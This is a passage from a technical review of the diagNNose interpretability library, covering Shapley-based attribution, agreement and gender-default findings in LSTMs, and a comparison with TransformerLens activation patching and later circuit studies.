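diagNNose divides the output of each operation in turn. At the ReLU, *a* adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after *b*, so it gets 1.5. Likewise, *b* adds 0 or −1 and gets −0.5. These two numbers enter the squaring step. There, 1.5 adds 2.25 if it comes first, and raises the output from 0.25 to 1 if it comes second. The average of 2.25 and 0.75 is again 1.5, which leaves −0.5 for *b*.

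The Shapley values of the function as a whole are different. With *a* alone the output is 4, with *b* alone it is 0, and with both it is 1. So *a* adds 4 or 1, and *b* adds 0 or −3, depending on whether it is added first or second.

| | *a* | *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, after ReLU | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Step by step, after squaring | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Whole function at once | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

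Each of the two attributions sums to the output, but they give the inputs different weight. The exact setting in diagNNose computes exact Shapley values for each operation, but the resulting attribution is not exact for the model as a whole. Jumelet's term, "propagated Shapley values", describes this setting better than "exact" does.

### All words at once, or one at a time

diagNNose offers two ways to divide a sentence. The `ShapleyDecomposer` gives every token its own contribution and adds one for the baseline, and all of them pass through the model together. Its documentation warns that the exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible beyond 10 tokens. The `ContextualDecomposer` follows CD and sets one token against all others combined. This needs only two contributions, but it takes a separate forward pass for each token and one more for the baseline.

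The table counts how often the code must evaluate one nonlinear operation, leaving aside the normal result and the baseline.

| Tokens | All at once, exact | All at once, 100 sampled orders | One at a time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 384 | 600 | 48 |
| 10 | 22,528 | 1,100 | 88 |
| 20 | 44,040,192 | 2,100 | 168 |

In the method that needs less computation, β and γ sum to the logit within each pass, but the β parts from different passes don't necessarily sum to it. For example, if an output of 1 requires three words to be present together, a two-way Shapley split gives each word ½ in its own pass, for a total of 1.5. The code collects the β parts without checking their sum.

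The `ContextualDecomposer` uses `GCDTensor`, a subclass of `ShapleyTensor` that replaces only the rule for multiplying two decomposed vectors entry by entry. A plain `ShapleyTensor` gives the phrase β₁β₂ plus half of each mixed product, β₁γ₂ and γ₁β₂. The GCD of 2019 would give the phrase all of one mixed product and none of the other, depending on which factor is the gate. `GCDTensor` has no rule of its own for multiplying whole matrices, as attention does, so the mixed products there are still halved. The class has only two partitions, and when it tracks a word's contribution, it puts the intercepts in γ. Excluding intercept interactions, as the 2019 study did, would require extending the class.

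More recent methods reduce the computation needed for Shapley values in other ways. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) represents the function as a tensor network, a chain of small linked arrays, and solves a system of *n* equations instead of evaluating 2ⁿ sets. The resulting Shapley values describe the model only as well as the tensor network does.

### DistilRoBERTa's error

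Jumelet used the `ShapleyDecomposer` to examine why DistilRoBERTa so often gets verb agreement wrong when a name follows a plural subject. Given "The athletes above Barbara" and a mask token in place of the verb, the model gave "approves" a higher logit than "approve". The contribution from "athletes" was too small to outweigh the negative contributions from other parts of the input. Jumelet concludes that the subject should contribute more in a model that has thoroughly learned agreement.

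The attribution describes the error more than it explains it. Jumelet didn't compare the sentence with one like "The athletes above the table", where the model usually succeeds, so the attribution can't show what is special about names. A small contribution from the subject also isn't always a sign of failure. Jumelet and colleagues had found a year earlier that an LSTM can choose the right singular verb even when the subject contributes little.

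### Singular and masculine as defaults

In that study, Jumelet and colleagues applied GCD to the same two-layer LSTM that Jumelet later included in the 2020 case study. They measured each word's share of the verb's logit in agreement sentences from the NounPP template, such as "The boys near the car greet". The subject was the largest contributor for plural verbs, but its share was surprisingly low for singular verbs, where words without grammatical number contributed strongly.

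They then kept only the part of the logits under study and checked whether it favoured the correct verb. All the accuracies below are percentages, calculated with the output layer's intercept included.

| Template | Subject, attractor | Full model | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercept interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | singular | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| | plural | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
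| NounPP | singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| | singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| | plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| | plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
| NamePP | singular, singular | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 76.2 |
| | plural, singular | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

The intercepts alone favour the singular verb in nearly every NounPP and NamePP sentence, whatever the subject is. A plural subject is almost always enough on its own to overcome this preference. Jumelet and colleagues call this pattern default reasoning, meaning that the model predicts a singular verb unless there is enough evidence for a plural. Frequency doesn't explain the default, since the plural forms of these verbs occurred over five times as often in the training corpus.

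In the last column, where the intercept interactions are removed, the correct verb still scores higher for singular subjects in 60.5% to 76.2% of cases. Singular nouns evidently carry some number information of their own, and the default adds to it. Jumelet and colleagues instead read this column as a strong preference for plural verbs.

The gender test uses sentence templates adapted from WinoBias, a corpus for measuring gender bias. One example is "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". One set of sentences uses unambiguous nouns like "king" and "bride", and another uses stereotyped job titles like "doctor" and "nurse". Each set has 500 sentences for each of the four combinations of subject and object. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the full model scored "he" higher than "she".

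| Subject, object | Unambiguous nouns | Job titles |
|---|---|---|
| male, male | 100 | 100 |
| male, female | 58.6 | 94.6 |
| female, male | 37.0 | 88.8 |
| female, female | 1.2 | 84.6 |

The model can use clear evidence that a sentence refers to a woman, but two stereotypically female jobs are rarely enough for it to favour "she". The intercepts alone favoured "he" in every sentence of both sets. Part of this preference comes from the output layer, whose intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". All else being equal, this difference would make "he" about five times as probable. The default here, "he", was also the more common form in training, occurring nearly four times as often as "she".

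The experiments gave similar results on a second LSTM. The paper describes the link between plural subjects and plural verbs as causal, which goes further than the method allows. A causal claim needs an intervention, but discarding part of a logit only rearranges the terms of one forward pass.

### How faithful are these attributions?

CD's results depend on its approximations. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on CD, notes that CD can't compute a word's exact impact because words interact in nonlinear ways. The division of credit between a phrase and its interactions is another source of error. GCD makes that division explicit, so a researcher can repeat an analysis with different interaction sets and see whether the conclusion holds, but GCD can't determine which set is right.

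Attribution methods can be tested on simple arithmetic, where the correct attribution is known. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a sequence and compared each number's attribution with its value. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that CD passed the addition test with a correlation of almost one. It was unreliable on subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, possibly because gates close to 0 or 1 barely respond to their inputs, which makes the factorised functions inaccurate. This is a serious weakness in CD, since the test is meant as a minimum requirement. It may matter less for GCD, which takes its asymmetric treatment of gates from layer-wise relevance propagation, a variant of which also passed the addition test.

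Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) object more broadly, in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, that different attribution methods can give vastly different results for the same model. They also object that a single score per word hides whether the word mattered by itself or through its interaction with neighbouring words. Their third objection is that replacing words with a neutral baseline, such as a zero vector, can produce inputs unlike any the model saw in training, and the model may behave erratically on them. diagNNose has a similar problem at every nonlinear operation, because it evaluates the operation on partial sums that never occur when the model runs normally.

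In the same paper, Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings of an artificial language from slightly corrupted ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy, so they must have relied on the language's rules, and a faithful method should give high interaction scores to symbols that a rule connects. Some methods recovered the rules, but only with certain baselines. They did not test CD. Success on artificial languages didn't reliably predict how a method performed on a large language model, a difficulty they call the Attribution Generalisation problem. Checking a diagNNose attribution method on a small model with known rules therefore gives useful evidence about the method, but it can't replace a test on the language model under study.

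## How it compares with TransformerLens and other later tools

Suppose a model reads "The athletes beside the table" and gives "approve" a higher logit than "approves". A probe tests whether an activation contains the subject's number, and feature attribution estimates how much each word contributed to the logit of "approve". Only an intervention, which changes the activation while the model runs, directly tests whether the output depends on that activation.

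The diagNNose documentation lists eight modules, which cover probes and attribution but not interventions. TransformerLens, a later library, is built around interventions. It is designed for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a trained network has learned. Neel Nanda created it in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, frustrated by how few open-source tools there were for examining a model's internals.

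### How TransformerLens works

Early versions of TransformerLens reimplemented every supported architecture. An analysis written for one model could then be run on the others, but each new architecture took a lot of work, and any departure from Hugging Face's code could introduce errors. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the replacement, `TransformerBridge`. It runs Hugging Face's own code and uses an adapter for each architecture to match the model's parts to common components, such as embeddings and attention.

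```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2", device="cpu")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The athletes beside the table")
layer_5 = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]
```

The last line retrieves the output of layer 5 for every token. The bridge gives access to every layer, while the Transformer wrapper in diagNNose gives access only to the top layer. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also lists names for the attention patterns, the inputs and outputs of each layer's feed-forward network (MLP), and the logits.

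Each name refers to a hook point, a place in the network that normally passes its input on unchanged. As TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains, a researcher can attach a function there. If the function returns a new tensor, that tensor replaces the activation, and the remaining layers use the new values. The `run_with_hooks` method removes these functions after the forward pass. Functions that a researcher attaches by hand stay in place, so forgetting to remove one can alter later experiments.

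The TransformerLens cache keeps all activations unless the researcher filters them by name. The `Extractor` in diagNNose can also filter by token and write each batch to disk, which is more convenient for training probes on a large corpus.

Old and new TransformerLens code can also give different activations for the same model. The earlier loader rewrote some weights by default to simplify analysis, while the bridge keeps the original weights. A researcher who wants to reuse a probe trained on the old activations needs to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores the old processing.

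TransformerLens 3.0 supported 9,000 models from 48 architectures in April 2026. By September, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* listed more than 15,000 models and 140 architecture families, including some newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV. But the TransformerLens bridge loads models through Hugging Face, so it can't normally load an LSTM saved as a plain PyTorch file, the kind of model diagNNose was first built for.

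### Patching the subject's number

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.patching` module calls the run that supplies the activation "clean" and the run that receives it "corrupted". In agreement tasks, the input sentences for both runs can be grammatical. The numbers below are illustrative.

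| Run | Input | Logit of "approve" minus logit of "approves" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The athletes beside the table | 2 |
| Corrupted | The athlete beside the table | −3 |
| Patched | The athlete beside the table, with one activation from the clean run | 1 |

The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1-(-3)}{2-(-3)} = 0.8$$

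A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. At a score of 1, the model prefers "approve" even though its input has a singular subject, so the activation carries information that affects the choice of verb. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and scores from separate patches need not add up to 1.

The guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends measuring a patch's effect by the difference between the two verbs' logits. Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold, and the log probability of one verb doesn't show whether the patch raised both verbs equally.

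In TransformerLens, the patch takes a few lines:

```python
_, clean = bridge.run_with_cache("The athletes beside the table")
name, pos = "blocks.5.hook_out", 2

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, pos] = clean[name][:, pos]
    return activation

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    "The athlete beside the table", fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)]
)
```

The subject's index is 2 if the tokenizer adds a start token before "The". The two sentences need the same number of tokens, or the patch will put one word's activation in another word's place.

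The index matters for another reason. The patching example in the TransformerLens documentation replaces a layer's output at every position. Every later layer then computes exactly what it did in the clean run, so recovery is 1 whichever layer the researcher chooses. To locate the number information, the researcher has to patch one position or one attention head at a time. (A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer.)

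Even then, some results are trivial. Patching the subject's embedding gives 1, because it turns one input into the other. Patching the last layer's output at the final token also gives 1, because the logits depend only on that output. The scores between these two points show where the model moves the subject's number to the position from which it predicts the verb.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so testing every head takes 144 patched runs per sentence pair. TransformerLens has functions for such sweeps, although their documentation still specifies the older model class. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. This needs less computation, but the estimates are linear approximations.

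Patching could also test the explanation for DistilRoBERTa's errors after names. The researcher would run the model on "The athletes above Barbara" and replace the activation at "Barbara" with the activation at "water" from "The athletes above water". If the model then predicted the plural verb, the name's activation would be part of the cause of the error.

### A circuit for agreement

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used interventions to trace agreement through Pythia-1B, a 16-layer Transformer. Their sentences resemble the NounPP template, such as "The key to the cabinet" followed by "is" or "are". They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out the task.

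They first scored MLP neurons with a gradient-based attribution method, treating the scores as hypotheses that interventions had to confirm. They added a few neurons by hand and removed those that made little difference. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject, the head in layer 13 carries the information to the last token, and eight neurons at that token influence the verb.

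Yao and colleagues ran two tests on 192 sentence pairs to measure the circuit's effect. On average, the model's log probability for the correct verb was 3.48 higher than for the incorrect one, which equals the difference in logits. When they replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, this margin fell to 0.76, a 78% drop that they call the circuit's necessity.

To test sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the sentence whose subject had the other number. This moved the margin from 3.48 to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have moved it to −3.48, so the recovery score is 5.77/6.96, or 83%. Patching the head together with all the neurons in the same layers and positions gave 88%, but used about 6,000 times as many neurons.

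The circuit also worked on 80 examples from Wikipedia text, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency. It failed on sentences with an added adverb, so it is not the model's complete mechanism for agreement. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. Selecting the circuit involved several judgement calls, and another circuit might do equally well.

Two findings relate to the earlier work with diagNNose. First, the subject neurons respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that aren't nouns. This fits the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues inferred from an LSTM, although the new evidence comes from interventions on a different kind of model. Second, a single direction in the head's output accounts for nearly all of the head's effect on agreement, so a linear probe suits this property well.

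A grammar suite would not have shown most of what changed during training. Pythia-1B got both sentences of a pair right 99.0% of the time after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% of the time when training ended at 143,000. But the main route changed from two heads in layer 15 to the one in layer 13, and the model came to rely on fewer neurons.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched individual heads in models from five families, using prompts in 29 languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject relied on heads that were more alike than those used by languages whose verbs don't. English was closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs change. Gidi and colleagues used artificial prompts that asked for a verb's conjugation and kept only those the models answered correctly, so the result may not carry over to ordinary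 sentences or to cases the models get wrong.

### Other tools, by function

Several other libraries and methods overlap with diagNNose. The table gives their main uses.

| Tool | Models | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| nnsight | Any PyTorch model | Reading and changing activations |
| pyvene | PyTorch models, including recurrent ones | Interventions, fixed or trained |
| Captum | PyTorch models | Attribution to inputs, layers or neurons |
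| Inseq | Hugging Face models that generate text | Attribution for each generated token |
| NeuroX | Language models | Probing and analysis of individual neurons |
| CD-T | Transformers | Contributions of internal components, circuits |

NDIF's *nnsight* can also run experiments remotely, so a researcher can study a model too large for their own computer. The 2025 study of grammatical concepts used nnsight to extract activations and run interventions. In pyvene, a researcher describes an intervention in a configuration, much as a diagNNose user describes an extraction. Pyvene can also learn which direction in an activation to change, which helps when no single neuron represents a property.

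Captum and Inseq are closer to diagNNose's attribution module. Captum offers many methods, including integrated gradients, and applies them to images as well as text. Inseq builds on Captum and handles generation token by token, which suits today's language models better than the single verb position in Jumelet's case study.

Ecosyste.ms' *NeuroX Toolkit* describes NeuroX as centred on probing, which makes it the closest equivalent to the probing half of diagNNose. NeuroX focuses more than diagNNose on which individual neurons encode a property.

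Contextual Decomposition for Transformers (CD-T) builds on the idea behind the `ContextualDecomposer`, but β can also be the part of a state that comes from an internal component, such as an attention head. A researcher can trace these parts from one component to the next to assemble a circuit without patching every head in turn, though confirming the circuit still requires an intervention.

### What diagNNose still offers

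The clearest advantage of diagNNose is still its access to LSTM gates. A general library such as nnsight can read the output of any PyTorch module, but PyTorch's standard LSTM doesn't output its gates, so a researcher would have to rewrite the LSTM first. This matters for research on recurrent models, a much smaller field now than in 2020.

The tools in the table also lack diagNNose's built-in grammar suites. These suites save less work than they once did, because BLiMP and MultiBLiMP are public and comparing two probabilities takes only a few lines of code. New code may even be safer for the suites that compare one word in two contexts, because diagNNose omits the softmax for Transformers.

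Propagating contributions forward is less distinctive, since CD-T also does this for Transformers, but `ShapleyTensor` covers LSTMs as well. Captum's best-known methods instead use gradients or change the input. TransformerLens can divide a logit among layers and heads, but this doesn't give each input word its own share.

### Upkeep and installation

The latest release of diagNNose is version 1.1, from March 2021. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / i-machine-think / diagNNose issue stats*, the project had received 69 issues and 20 pull requests by February 2025, none of them in the preceding year. Jumelet had opened 64 of the issues, so most of them probably served as a to-do list and don't indicate a large group of users.

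Other figures suggest limited uptake. In June 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed 80 GitHub stars, one dependent repository and 38 downloads in a month for diagNNose. Depscope's *transformer-lens* listed 19,350 downloads a week for TransformerLens in May 2026. Download counts include automated installations, but these can hardly explain such a large difference. NeuroX is more similar to diagNNose, with 103 stars and no code changes between October 2023 and May 2025.

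diagNNose is difficult to install in 2026 because of its dependencies. One of them is torchtext, a PyTorch library for handling text. The example on diagNNose's package page imports the `Example` class from `torchtext.data`. Torchtext moved this class to a "legacy" package in version 0.9 and later removed it, so the example fails at its first line with the last torchtext release, 0.18.0, even if pip installs everything.

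A fix from torchtext is unlikely because its developers paused active development in September 2023. The prebuilt packages for torchtext 0.18.0 cover Python 3.8 to 3.12. diagNNose 1.1 was adapted to version 4.0 of the transformers library, which had reached version 5.12.1 by August 2026.

Running diagNNose unchanged would require an isolated environment with versions of Python, PyTorch, torchtext and transformers from around early 2021. This setup is reasonable for reproducing an old experiment, but it rules out most current models. Someone who only needs LSTM gates may find it easier to copy the recurrent model class into their own code and update it, which the licence allows.
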